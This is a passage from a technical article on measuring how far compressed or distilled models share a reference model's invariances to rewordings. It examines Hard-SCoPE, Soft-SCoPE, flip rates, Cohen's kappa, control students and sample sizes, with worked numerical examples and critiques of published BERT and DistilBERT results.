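| **Large model changes its label** | 2 | 8 |

With the large model as the reference, 90 pairs count and the small model keeps its label on 68 of them, for a Hard-SCoPE of 76%. With the small model as the reference, only 70 pairs count and the large model keeps its label on the same 68, for a score of 97%. The large model ignores nearly everything the small one ignores, but the small model responds to many changes that the large one ignores. Soft-SCoPE also differs between the two directions, because the total is divided by 90 in the first and 70 in the second. Each pair has the same weight in both, since the distance between the two changes is symmetric.

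Searching for pairs adds a second reason for the two scores to differ, because the search produces different pairs for each reference. It also leaves few pairs to exclude, so most of the difference between the scores comes from using different pairs.

### Choosing what counts as unchanged

Hard-SCoPE suits a product that acts only on the model's label. Soft-SCoPE is more informative if the product also uses the probabilities, for example to rank results or to send doubtful cases to a person. If the product has its own threshold, the tester can apply it before scoring. For example, a moderation filter might remove posts when the probability of "offensive" is at least 0.90 and keep the rest. If target A's first probability is for "offensive", the rewording changes the filter's action from remove to keep, although the most probable label is the same.

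The tester can also use a tolerance, counting either model as invariant if its probabilities move by no more than a chosen L1 distance. With a tolerance of 0.10, the reference (0.04), target B (0.06) and target D (0.04) pass, while targets A and C (0.70 each) fail. This corrects the odd result that target D fails Hard-SCoPE after a tiny move while target A passes after a large one. But target D did change its label, and a user would notice that. The tester also has to choose the tolerance in advance, because otherwise it's easy to pick one that favours the preferred model.

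The distance function matters less when there are only two labels. The Euclidean distance, which squares the differences before adding them, is then the L1 distance divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so the targets stay in the same order. With more labels, the order can change. If two models' changes differ by 0.30 on one label, the opposite difference may fall on a single other label or be spread equally over three. The L1 distance is 0.60 in both cases, but the Euclidean distance is 0.42 in the first and 0.35 in the second. The KL divergence, which Rawal and Toneva tried in the search, cannot simply replace the L1 distance in Soft-SCoPE, because it compares two sets of probabilities and the changes contain negative numbers.

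The slope of the decay affects the size of the scores. With four labels, the distance can be as large as 3 even when both models keep their labels, so $1-d/2$ could become negative. A tester could use $1-d/4$ instead, which works for any number of labels. This would raise target A's score from 0.67 to 0.84 and target B's from 0.99 to 0.995, keeping their order but halving the gap between them. Soft-SCoPE values from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same slope.

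### Differences in confidence

Two models can give the same labels with very different confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.80. Differences in calibration don't affect Hard-SCoPE, but they can change Soft-SCoPE considerably.

Suppose an engineer recalibrates target A with a temperature of 2, which flattens its probabilities as in distillation. Its probability now drops from 0.81 to 0.55 instead of from 0.95 to 0.60, and its Soft-SCoPE rises from 0.67 to 0.76, even though its labels and its ability to distinguish inputs haven't changed.

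Extreme confidence can also hide a change. With two labels, if a model's margin falls from 8 to 5, its probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.993, which barely affects Soft-SCoPE. An equal fall in margin from 3.5 to 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.62. An overconfident student could therefore score better than a less confident one just because its probabilities start so close to 1.

To reduce this problem, the tester can use separate labelled data to choose a temperature for each model that makes its confidence match its accuracy, then report Soft-SCoPE with and without this correction. If the two scores rank the targets differently, the ranking depends on calibration. The uncorrected score is still relevant for a product that uses the raw probabilities. If the tester has to estimate the probabilities by sampling a commercial model's answers, random variation in those estimates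 will also look like movement.

### Reporting each model's flip rate

A simpler method measures each model's flip rate, the share of pairs on which its label changes. It needs no reference model or probabilities, and for a fixed list of meaning-preserving changes it equals the failure rate in Ribeiro and colleagues' invariance tests. It also detects instability that a change in accuracy can hide. *perturber* replaced words in science questions with easily confused ones and found a net change in accuracy near zero for every model, although around fifty of each model's answers changed.

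Flip rates do not show whether two models change their labels on the same pairs. If a reference and a target each have a flip rate of 20% on 100 pairs, they could change their labels on the same 20 pairs or on two entirely different sets of 20.

| | Both keep | Only the target changes | Only the reference changes | Both change | Hard-SCoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80/80 = 100% |
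| Different pairs | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60/80 = 75% |

In the first case, the target ignores everything the reference ignores. In the second, a quarter of the rewordings that don't change the reference's answer do change the target's. A report that gave only the two flip rates would not distinguish these cases.

Published flip rates are also hard to compare because researchers define them differently. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which changed the names and number formats in school mathematics problems, counts a flip only when a correct answer becomes wrong. Under that definition, a model that gets 40% of the original problems right cannot have a flip rate above 40%, so a weak model may look more stable than a strong one.

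*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts every change of label as a flip. Under one type of perturbation, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both had flip rates of about 19.5%, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano. The paper concludes that GPT-4.1-Nano lost more correct answers while Qwen more often switched between wrong ones. Qwen could also have lost as many correct answers as GPT-4.1-Nano and corrected more of its wrong ones. Separate counts of changes from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct would show which happened.

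Whether the score counts pairs or base inputs can matter even more. Wani and colleagues applied several versions of each image change to a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Across all the types of change, its answer differed on 7.9% of pairs, but 37.6% of the images had at least one version that changed the answer. For questions with several paraphrases, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares the answer to the original wording with the majority answer to the paraphrases. If two of five paraphrases change the answer, that measure records no mismatch, while the flip rate over pairs is 40%. The same choice arises with Hard-SCoPE when each base input has several perturbed versions, so the tester should state which unit the score counts.

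Flip rates measure how often the reference itself is unstable, which Hard-SCoPE leaves out. With a fixed list of perturbations, a tester can report both measures by publishing four counts: the pairs on which both models keep their labels, only the reference does, only the target does, or neither does. Readers can then calculate each model's flip rate and Hard-SCoPE in either direction.

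## Telling inheritance from general stability

A model that has learned nothing can get a perfect Hard-SCoPE. Rawal and Toneva found an example when they studied how BERT acquires its invariances. They compared 21 checkpoints (saved copies of the model), spaced evenly through one training run, with the finished model on synonym pairs. To make each checkpoint classify film reviews, they trained only a final output layer. The earliest checkpoint was saved before training began, so its internal weights were random. It labelled every review "positive", which was right about half the time. Its Hard-SCoPE was 1, and its agreement with the finished model was about 0.8 on both base and perturbed inputs.

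Both numbers follow from the untrained model calling every review positive, however the review is perturbed. It agrees with the reference, the finished model, only on reviews that the finished model also calls positive, so the finished model must have called about 80% of the reviews positive. Only about half of them were positive, so it must have got roughly 30% or more wrong.

Soft-SCoPE did better here, rising gradually across checkpoints, though for typos it stayed nearly flat and then rose suddenly towards the end. For most of training, it was higher for synonyms than for typos. But Soft-SCoPE exposed the untrained model only because that model's probabilities changed while its label did not. A model with frozen probabilities would do well on both scores. With the same decay as in the earlier examples, if a synonym moves the reference's probabilities by an L1 distance of 0.04, the frozen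 model gets a weight of 0.98 for that pair.

### Correcting for chance

Constant models are easy to spot, but any target that rarely changes its label will also get a high Hard-SCoPE, whatever the reference.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 pairs from a fixed list, and the reference keeps its label on 800 of them. The table shows how often two targets keep theirs.

| | Where the reference keeps its label (800 pairs) | Where the reference changes its label (200 pairs) | Hard-SCoPE | Kappa |
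|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 720 (90%) | 180 (90%) | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Target B | 680 (85%) | 60 (30%) | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Target A has the higher Hard-SCoPE, but it is just as stable where the reference is unstable. Target B's reactions depend heavily on the reference's. The last column measures this with Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{obs}-p_{exp}}{1-p_{exp}}$$

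Here $p_{obs}$ is the share of pairs on which both models keep their labels or both change them, and $p_{exp}$ is the share expected from two unrelated models that keep and change labels at the same overall rates as these two. Target A and the reference both keep their labels on 720 pairs and both change them on 20, so $p_{obs}$ is 0.74. The reference keeps its label on 80% of pairs and target A keeps its label on 90%, so $p_{exp}$ is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, also 0.74, and kappa is 0. For target B, $p_{obs}$ is 0.82 and $p_{exp}$ is 0.644, so kappa is 0.176/0.356, or about 0.49.

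Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in a paper also called *Beyond Accuracy*, used kappa to test whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same pictures more often than expected by chance. The calculation is the same with "kept" and "changed" in place of "right" and "wrong".

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa by supposing that one model copies the other's response with some probability and otherwise responds at random. If both models have the same overall rates, kappa equals the probability of copying. If the rates differ, kappa has to be divided by a correction factor, which is 0.90 for target B. This gives a copying probability of 0.55, which is also the difference between the 85% and the 30% in the table.

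Kappa is a poor guide to which model to deploy. Target A changes its label on 100 of the 1,000 pairs and target B on 260, so a user who wants stable answers may well prefer A. Kappa's maximum is also lower when the target and the reference change their labels at different rates. A target that kept its label on 98% of these pairs could not score above 0.15, however closely it followed the reference.

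Klein and colleagues also prove that kappa is 0 whenever exactly one of the two models never varies. The always-positive checkpoint would therefore get 0 against any reference that sometimes changes its label. On searched synonym pairs, the reference never changes its label, so every imperfect target would also get 0. Using kappa therefore requires a fixed list with some perturbations hard enough to change the reference's answers. When comparing accuracy, Klein and colleagues advise aiming for about 75% correct and no more than 90%, and similar figures would suit the share of labels kept.

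A positive kappa is still not evidence of inheritance, because some inputs are easier than others. Swapping in a synonym rarely changes the positive label of "an utter masterpiece", but it can easily change the label of a lukewarm review. Suppose half of the 1,000 pairs are so easy that every competent model keeps its label, and on the other half two unrelated models each keep theirs 60% of the time, independently. Both then keep their labels on 680 pairs and both change them on 80. Hard-SCoPE is 0.85, the same as for target B, and kappa is 0.25, even though the models are unrelated. To find out how much of target B's kappa of 0.49 came from the reference, the tester has to compare it with the kappa of a model that never learned from the reference.

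### Students with different teachers

The colour experiment by Ojha and colleagues is a good model for such a comparison. The teacher was a ResNet50, a convolutional network (the standard design for image recognition before transformers), and the students were smaller ResNet18s. Only the teacher had seen altered colours in training. Ojha and colleagues distilled students by three methods. In the first, the student matched the teacher's output probabilities. In the second, contrastive distillation, the student's late-stage features for an image had to resemble the teacher's features for that image and differ from the teacher's features for images of other classes. In the third, the student copied the teacher's features from a middle layer.

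They then repeated the distillation with an ordinary ResNet50 that had no colour training as the teacher. The table gives the percentage of images on which each student kept its prediction after a colour change. The colour-trained teacher scored 92.5%.

| Student | Colour-trained teacher | Ordinary teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Matched output probabilities | 82.1 | 74.0 |
| Contrastive | 79.5 | 71.3 |
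| Copied middle-layer features | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| Independent (no teacher) | 71.3 | 71.3 |

The student that matched output probabilities closed 10.8 points (51%) of the 21.2-point gap between the independent student and the colour-trained teacher. The contrastive student closed 8.2 points (39%), and the student that copied middle-layer features closed almost none.

Matching the output probabilities of an ordinary teacher added 2.7 points (second column), so about a quarter of the 10.8-point gain did not depend on the teacher's colour training. The other 8.1 points did. The contrastive student gained practically the same amount from the colour-trained teacher and nothing from an ordinary one. Without this control, matching probabilities would have looked like the better way to pass on colour invariance.

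The 2.7 points could have come from the ordinary teacher's tolerance of colour changes or from training on soft labels. To test the second possibility, Ojha and colleagues trained a student without a teacher, on soft labels made from the correct answers and random noise. This student was slightly more stable than the independent student but much less stable than the one with a colour-trained teacher.

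Ojha and colleagues found a similar transfer for cropping, but that result is harder to interpret. The student distilled from a teacher trained on random crops was 68.8% accurate, and the independent student was 64.8% accurate. A more accurate model tends to give two crops of an image the same label because it labels both correctly, so higher accuracy could explain some of the distilled student's stability. In the colour experiment, the two students' accuracies differed by only one percentage point.

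Transfer was much weaker between different kinds of network. When the teacher was a Swin transformer and the student was still a ResNet18, matching output probabilities raised the student's stability by about 2 points over a range of stronger colour changes, compared with about 15 points when the teacher was a ResNet50. Ojha and colleagues think the differences in architecture are too great for current distillation methods to overcome. If a test finds no inheritance, the same teacher may still pass on invariances to a student with a more similar architecture.

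### Pairs from an unrelated model

Ojha and colleagues used another kind of control when they tested whether students inherit a teacher's weaknesses. They slightly altered 5,000 images to fool the teacher, kept the roughly 85% that did, and showed those to the students. When the teacher was VGG19 and the student was VGG11, a smaller convolutional network of the same family, the images fooled the independent student 62.3% of the time and the distilled students 69.7% to 79.8% of the time.

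Ojha and colleagues tested whether distillation had made the students easier to fool in general, using new images made to fool a ResNet18 that had played no part in training them. These images fooled the independent student 69.0% of the time and the distilled students 70.5% to 70.7% of the time. The gap was less than 2 points, compared with 7 to 17 points on images made to fool the teacher, so most of the distilled students' extra vulnerability was specific to the teacher. When the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a ResNet18, even images made to fool the teacher fooled distilled and independent students about equally often.

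This control would work just as well for invariances. The tester searches for one set of pairs on the teacher and another on an unrelated model of similar quality, then scores the distilled and independent students on both. If the distilled student leads by as much on the unrelated model's pairs as on the teacher's, it has become more stable in general. If it leads only on the teacher's pairs, it has picked up something particular to the teacher.

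### A teacher that knows nothing

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, used a more extreme control than noisy labels. They replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which keeps the form of distillation but removes all information from the teacher. They counted knowledge as transferred only if the distilled student resembled the teacher more than both this control and an independently trained model did.

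Many apparent successes failed the test. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, a distilled ResNet18 agreed with a ResNet50 on 50.3% of images, and an independent ResNet18 agreed with it on 50.2%. The best student of the empty teacher agreed with the ResNet50 on 50.7% and was also the most accurate. Evidence of inheritance was clearer in small language models trained on Shakespeare, where a student half as wide as its teacher agreed with it on 78.6% of predictions, compared with 74.8% for both kinds of control.

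These figures show that a distilled student can improve on an independent one without learning anything from its teacher, so an independent student is not a sufficient control on its own. A student trained on equal probabilities can serve as a second control, and training it takes no more compute than training the distilled one. The figures measure agreement on ordinary inputs, so they don't show how much invariance passes from teacher to student.

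It also helps to separate the inputs the teacher gets right from those it gets wrong. In one of the Shakespeare experiments, where student and teacher were the same size, distillation raised agreement with the teacher's wrong predictions by up to 10 points and with its correct ones by just over 2. Part of the difference is probably because separately trained models already agree on many correct answers, which leaves less room for improvement. For the same reason, a student that keeps its teacher's wrong answer when the input is reworded is better evidence of inheritance than one that keeps a correct answer.

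### A second run of the reference

The independent student provides a floor for the scores, but the ceiling is harder to set. The reference's own score is too high, because the search favours it by picking the rewording that moves it least. Some of that stability comes by chance from the reference's random starting weights. The reference keeps its label on every pair that counts towards Hard-SCoPE, and any other model will usually score lower, even one trained the same way from a different random start.

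A fixed list has the same problem, because Hard-SCoPE leaves out the pairs on which the reference changed its label. Suppose a second run of the reference is as stable as the first, keeping its label on 80% of all pairs, and kappa between the two runs is 0.5. The second run's Hard-SCoPE is then 90%, so target B's 85% is 5 points below what the reference itself scores when rerun, rather than 15 points below an achievable 100%.

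Rawal and Toneva's checkpoints suggest that such shortfalls are normal. When they used the checkpoint just before each one as its reference, Soft-SCoPE stayed moderate for most of the training run and rose only near the end. Even checkpoints of the same model, one-twentieth of the training run apart, shared only some of their invariances.

With a floor and a ceiling, the tester can report what share of the gap the student closed:

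$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{distilled student}-\text{independent student}}{\text{second run}-\text{independent student}}$$

If the independent student scores 90%, the distilled student 94% and the second run 96%, distillation closed two-thirds of the gap between the independent student and the second run. This fraction is erratic when the gap is small, so the three scores should appear next to it. It can also exceed 1, because the distilled student learned from this particular reference and may share quirks with it that the second run lacks.

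Training a large model twice is expensive, but researchers have already done it for BERT. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT that differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Each took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Rawal and Toneva's checkpoints came from the same release. The 25 versions give only an approximate ceiling for a student distilled from the original BERT, because they are not exact reruns of it. The original beat all of them on one standard task and did worse than them on another.

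The 25 versions also show that runs with similar accuracy can behave differently, so an invariance found in one may be absent from another. Sellam and colleagues tested them on sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone with a stated occupation. Accuracy was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation between each model's gender bias and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, mostly because of the random start.

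Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, and few companies would retrain their own just for a test. Repeating only the fine-tuning with a new random seed takes less compute, but the two copies then share most of their training. They will probably resemble each other more than two full runs would, which would set the ceiling too high and make the student look worse than it should.

### How many inputs and training runs

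The 50 base inputs that Rawal and Toneva found sufficient are far too few for comparing two students. Suppose a distilled and an independent student react differently on 10% of pairs. With 50 pairs, they would differ on only five, and all five would have to favour the distilled student for the difference to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 872 pairs, the test would detect a true difference of about 2.7 percentage points 80% of the time.

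Estimating kappa precisely also takes a large sample. Klein and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap to calculate an interval for it. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, recalculates kappa, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated values gives the interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and they advise using at least 1,000. For target B's 1,000 pairs, the interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.56, well above target A's kappa of zero.

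These calculations assume that every pair comes from a different base input. If the tester makes five rewordings of each of 200 reviews, the 1,000 pairs are not independent, because the prediction for a borderline review may flip under all five. With a correlation of 0.5 between rewordings of the same review, the 1,000 pairs hold about as much information as 333 independent ones. The tester can allow for this in the bootstrap by resampling whole reviews, each with all its rewordings. Adding reviews improves precision faster than adding rewordings.

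More inputs cannot make up for too few training runs, because a claim that a distillation method passes on an invariance also covers students and teachers not yet trained. Ojha and colleagues trained two students for each method. The two students' colour scores were within a few tenths of a point of each other, but both students had the same teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues used three teachers, with ten students per teacher for each setting. On images of house numbers, one teacher passed on measurable knowledge at most settings and another almost none.

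Sellam and colleagues extended the bootstrap to account for chance in both the training runs and the test examples by resampling the two together. When they compared two ways of training BERT to reduce gender bias, the p-value for the difference was 0.005 when resampling only the runs, 0.053 when resampling only the examples, and 0.132 when resampling both. The last value is weak evidence of any difference. An inheritance test can gain some precision by giving each distilled student and its independent counterpart the same starting weights and data order, then resampling them as a pair. With only two or three teachers, there is little to resample, and showing each teacher's results separately is more honest.

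### Setting a tolerance in advance

Singh recommends an equivalence test for showing that two models are equivalent, for example that a student is as invariant as a second run of its teacher. The tester declares a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and calls the models equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within that margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small enough test will never find one. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a margin in advance.

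Suppose the student scores 94% and the second run 95% on the same 872 pairs, and on 8% of the pairs one model keeps its label while the other changes it. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +0.6 points. The interval includes zero, so the tester has not shown that the models differ, but it also extends below −2 points, so the tester has not shown that they are equivalent.

Singh's formula gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing if the two models really are equal:

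$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of pairs on which exactly one model keeps its label, and $m$ is the margin. With $p_d$ at 8% and $m$ at 2 points, $n$ is 1,237. Halving the margin would quadruple $n$. If the student is truly 1 point worse, only 1 point of the margin is left, and $n$ rises to nearly 5,000, several times the size of the film-review test set.

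A company replacing a model may not mind if the new one is more stable than the old, as long as it still responds to real changes in meaning. It then needs to check only the lower end of the interval. In the example, that end is −2.6, so the student would still not pass with a 2-point margin. It would pass with a 3-point margin, so the tester has to choose the margin before seeing the result.

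## What the scores show that accuracy and agreement miss

Rawal and Toneva tested Hard-SCoPE and Soft-SCoPE on classifiers built from BERT, DistilBERT, four smaller versions of BERT, and GPT-2. All these models date from 2018 and 2019, so the results are weak evidence about current models. But they show where the two scores lead to a different conclusion from accuracy or agreement.

*Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced two measures of how closely a compressed BERT mimics the original, one for its labels and one for its probabilities. It also examined how well compressed models withstand adversarial attacks. A compressed model could do well on all these tests and still change its label on rewordings that leave the original's label unchanged.

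Rawal and Toneva fine-tuned every model for five passes over SST-2, a collection of about 67,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and tested it on 872 others. They repeated the experiments on AG News, with 120,000 training articles and 2,000 test articles chosen at random. For each reference model and kind of perturbation, they generated the pairs three times and averaged the scores. Their standard errors therefore reflect random variation in generating the pairs but not in fine-tuning, because Rawal and Toneva report no repeated fine-tuning runs.

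### DistilBERT on synonyms and typos

BERT was 93% accurate on the film reviews and DistilBERT was 89.49% accurate, 3.51 points lower. The table gives DistilBERT's scores with BERT as the reference. On each dataset, the two middle scores were close together, so both columns show the same range.

| | Synonyms, Hard-SCoPE | Synonyms, Soft-SCoPE | Typos, Hard-SCoPE | Typos, Soft-SCoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
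| Film reviews | 0.96 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.99 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.34 |

On the film reviews, DistilBERT changed its label on 4% of the synonym pairs and 16% to 19% of the typo pairs, although BERT kept its label on all of them. On the news articles, the figures were 1% for synonyms and 21% to 27% for typos. These differences are too large to come from the choice of test sentences, since the margin of error with 872 pairs is less than 3 points. A user could not have learned from the accuracy gap that typos were the problem.

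DistilBERT's probabilities also moved differently from BERT's when its label stayed the same. Dividing Soft-SCoPE by Hard-SCoPE gives an average weight of 0.74 to 0.80 on the news synonyms but only 0.43 to 0.47 on the news typos.

Rawal and Toneva conclude that distillation hurts typo invariance much more than synonym invariance. The scores show that DistilBERT shares less of BERT's typo invariance than of its synonym invariance, but typos may disturb any model more. BERT's own probabilities changed more under typos than under synonyms. In the paper's five printed examples, every synonym version changes one word, while two of the typo versions change two.

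A typo can also change how a language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. A misspelled word often breaks into several unfamiliar fragments, which complicates comparisons between models. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which studies GPT-2 and the newer Qwen2.5 models, leaves out one comparison of their internal layers partly for this reason.

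Rawal and Toneva report no independent student, so it remains unclear whether distillation or DistilBERT's smaller size is to blame.

### The masked-word explanation

BERT and DistilBERT learned by guessing hidden words in English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Many words could fill the gap in "a warm, ___ film", so a model trained this way may learn to treat such words as interchangeable. Rawal and Toneva suggest that this is why both models became invariant to synonyms, and that they share less invariance to typos because their training text contained few misspellings.

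Rawal and Toneva did not test this explanation, though it is plausible. A direct test would train two copies of a small model, one of them on text with added misspellings, and compare their typo scores. The existing evidence is mixed. BERT's checkpoints came to share the finished model's synonym invariance earlier in training than its typo invariance, which fits the explanation. But Rawal and Toneva also report a similar gap between GPT-2 and its distilled version, which learned by predicting the next word, so the pattern can't depend on guessing hidden words.

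DistilBERT's history makes its scores harder to interpret. According to *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (2019), its developers built it from some of BERT's layers and then trained it to imitate BERT at general language prediction. Rawal and Toneva then fine-tuned it on the film reviews in the same way as every other model, so it was never trained to imitate the fine-tuned BERT that served as the reference. A shared invariance would count as inherited if it came from the copied layers or the imitation training, but it could also have come from training on the same text and film reviews as BERT.

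### GPT-2 is closer in accuracy but shares less

Rawal and Toneva also compared DistilBERT and GPT-2, using BERT as the reference. GPT-2 was closer to BERT in accuracy, so someone choosing a replacement for BERT by accuracy would have picked GPT-2. But DistilBERT agreed with BERT more often, on both base and perturbed inputs, and shared more of its invariances to synonyms and typos.

Rawal and Toneva describe DistilBERT as only slightly ahead of GPT-2 on Hard-SCoPE but substantially ahead on Soft-SCoPE, without stating the values. With 872 pairs, a lead of a point or two on Hard-SCoPE could be chance. GPT-2 had never learned from BERT but scored nearly as high on Hard-SCoPE, which suggests that DistilBERT would have kept most of its labels without learning from BERT. The models differed more in how their probabilities moved, which Hard-SCoPE does not measure.

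Rawal and Toneva attribute DistilBERT's lead to its architecture. BERT and DistilBERT read a whole sentence at once, while GPT-2 reads from left to right. But GPT-2 was also trained on different text and splits words into different tokens, so the same typo changes its input differently. DistilBERT, unlike GPT-2, also started from BERT's layers and was trained to match its predictions. Any of these differences, or a difference in confidence, could have produced the lead. Soft-SCoPE depends on calibration, and Rawal and Toneva report no correction for it.

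In this comparison, Soft-SCoPE favoured DistilBERT over GPT-2, but so did ordinary agreement on the test set, which requires no perturbations. Only the accuracy gap favoured GPT-2.

### Swapping the names of groups

The experiment with protected groups is a better example of agreement changing without a similar change in shared invariance. With BERT again as the reference, Rawal and Toneva found that DistilBERT agreed with it less often after group swaps than after synonym swaps, but its Hard-SCoPE and Soft-SCoPE scores were about the same for both. Those scores were lower for typos than for either kind of swap.

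This can happen because agreement depends on which way the target's labels change. Suppose there are only two labels, BERT keeps its label on 1,000 pairs, and DistilBERT agrees with it on 900 of the base sentences. The numbers below are invented.

| | Changes away from BERT's label | Changes to BERT's label | Agreement after the change | Hard-SCoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 25 | 25 | 900 (90%) | 95% |
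| Group swaps | 45 | 5 | 860 (86%) | 95% |

DistilBERT changes its label 50 times in each row. The synonym changes cancel out in the agreement rate, while most of the group-swap changes reduce it. A tester who looked only at agreement might wrongly conclude that DistilBERT is more sensitive to group names than to synonyms.

A high score on group swaps is not evidence that either model treats groups fairly. If changing "men" to "women" altered BERT's label but another swap did not, the search would select the other swap and the score would not reflect the bias. A bias audit should use a fixed list that includes every swap of interest.

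Rawal and Toneva take the similar scores for group swaps and synonyms as further support for the masked-word explanation, since both changes replace whole words. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that models handle real words better than misspelled ones.

### BERTs of five sizes

For their experiments on size, Rawal and Toneva used the compact models that Turc and colleagues released with *Well-Read Students Learn Better*. BERT-Tiny has 2 layers and represents each token with 128 numbers. BERT-Mini has 4 layers and uses 256 numbers, BERT-Small has 4 and uses 512, BERT-Medium has 8 and uses 512, and BERT-Base, the model used in the earlier experiments, has 12 and uses 768. These models learned from similar text but not from one another, so the experiments can show shared invariances but not inheritance.

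Rawal and Toneva describe the direction of these results, for synonyms on the film reviews, without stating the scores.

| Measure | BERT-Tiny as the reference | BERT-Base as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on perturbed inputs | higher for targets close to BERT-Tiny in size | higher for larger targets |
| Hard-SCoPE | tends to be higher for larger targets | higher for larger targets |
| Soft-SCoPE | similar for all targets | higher for larger targets |

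With BERT-Base as the reference, every measure falls as the target shrinks, so a team replacing a large model with a smaller one would reach the same conclusion from any of them. With BERT-Tiny as the reference, the small models appear most similar by agreement, but the large models score higher on Hard-SCoPE.

Accuracy explains much of this disagreement. If BERT-Tiny were 85% accurate, a target with 93% accuracy would disagree with it on at least 8% of the reviews, but a target with 86% accuracy might disagree on only 1%. The more accurate target agrees less often because it corrects BERT-Tiny's mistakes. Correcting a mistake does not lower Hard-SCoPE, as long as the target gives the corrected label on both versions of the sentence.

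Rawal and Toneva then averaged each target's scores over all the reference models. Larger targets still had the highest shared invariance. The pattern was the same for news articles and group swaps, and they report a similar one for GPT-2 and OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

### When agreement gives the same ranking

Rawal and Toneva also measured the Pearson correlation $r$ between Soft-SCoPE and agreement on perturbed inputs across targets of different sizes. An $r$ of 1 means that two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.97 with BERT-Base as the reference but only 0.011 with BERT-Tiny. They report that the accuracy gap and agreement on base inputs also became poor predictors of Soft-SCoPE as the reference got smaller.

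These correlations are extremely uncertain because five model sizes leave only four targets for each reference. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.96 to 0.96 for the BERT-Tiny result and 0.13 to nearly 1 for the BERT-Base result. Even the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. The argument about accuracy is a better reason to believe they differ, because it implies that agreement and invariance will favour different targets when the reference is weak.

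Taken at face value, the results mean that Soft-SCoPE adds little when ranking smaller models against the largest one in the same family, because agreement on perturbed inputs would put them in nearly the same order. But a team can't learn from a ranking how often the replacement will change its answer, and the group swaps show that agreement can mislead when comparing kinds of perturbation. Hard-SCoPE also takes almost no extra work, because a tester who has measured agreement on both versions of each input already has all the labels needed to compute it.

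Soft-SCoPE is more informative when the reference is smaller than the target. Rawal and Toneva expect this to be common, because the inner workings of small models are easier to study and researchers may want to know whether a larger model behaves the same way. It would also arise when a company upgrades from a small model to a large one and wants to keep the old model's stability.

### More shared invariances, or more stability

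Rawal and Toneva conclude that larger models share more invariances with models of any size, while smaller models share fewer of the larger models' invariances. They suggest that large language models may succeed partly because they have a wide variety of invariances. A simpler explanation is that larger models change their labels less often, whichever model is the reference.

A set of invented rates can reproduce every Hard-SCoPE result in the size experiments, even if no model responds to anything particular about the reference. Suppose each model kept its label on a fixed share of pairs, whichever model the tester used as the reference: 84% for BERT-Tiny, 87% for BERT-Mini, 90% for BERT-Small, 93% for BERT-Medium and 96% for BERT-Base. With BERT-Tiny as the reference, Hard-SCoPE would rise from 87% for BERT-Mini to 96% for BERT-Base. With BERT-Base as the reference, it would fall from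 93% for BERT-Medium to 84% for BERT-Tiny. Larger targets would also have the highest averages.

Higher accuracy could produce such stability, and may have done so in Ojha and colleagues' image-cropping experiment. The training settings may have added to the difference. Rawal and Toneva used the same learning rate for every model, but very small models often need a higher one, so BERT-Tiny and BERT-Mini may have performed worse than they could have.

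The Soft-SCoPE results are harder to explain by general stability alone. Larger targets scored higher than smaller ones on BERT-Base's pairs but about the same on BERT-Tiny's. If larger models were just more stable, they should have scored higher on both. The difference could mean that larger models respond to rewording in similar ways, which would be a genuine shared property. It could also come from differences in confidence. On BERT-Tiny's pairs, the larger targets kept more labels without getting a higher Soft-SCoPE, so their average weight on those pairs must have been lower. This means their probabilities moved less like BERT-Tiny's, possibly because they were more confident and their probabilities changed more.

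Rawal and Toneva do not report the two controls that would decide between these explanations: how often each target keeps its label when the reference changes its own, and how a second fine-tuning run of the reference would score. A team replacing BERT-Base can do without these controls, since both explanations predict that a smaller BERT will change its label more often. They matter for the broader claim that large models contain the invariances of small ones.

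Each target was tested on pairs from several references, so a tester could still adapt the control that uses pairs from an unrelated model, as in these invented results.

| Hard-SCoPE | BERT-Base's pairs | BERT-Tiny's pairs, if only stability differs | BERT-Tiny's pairs, if small models also share something |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Medium | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| BERT-Mini | 88% | 85% | 92% |

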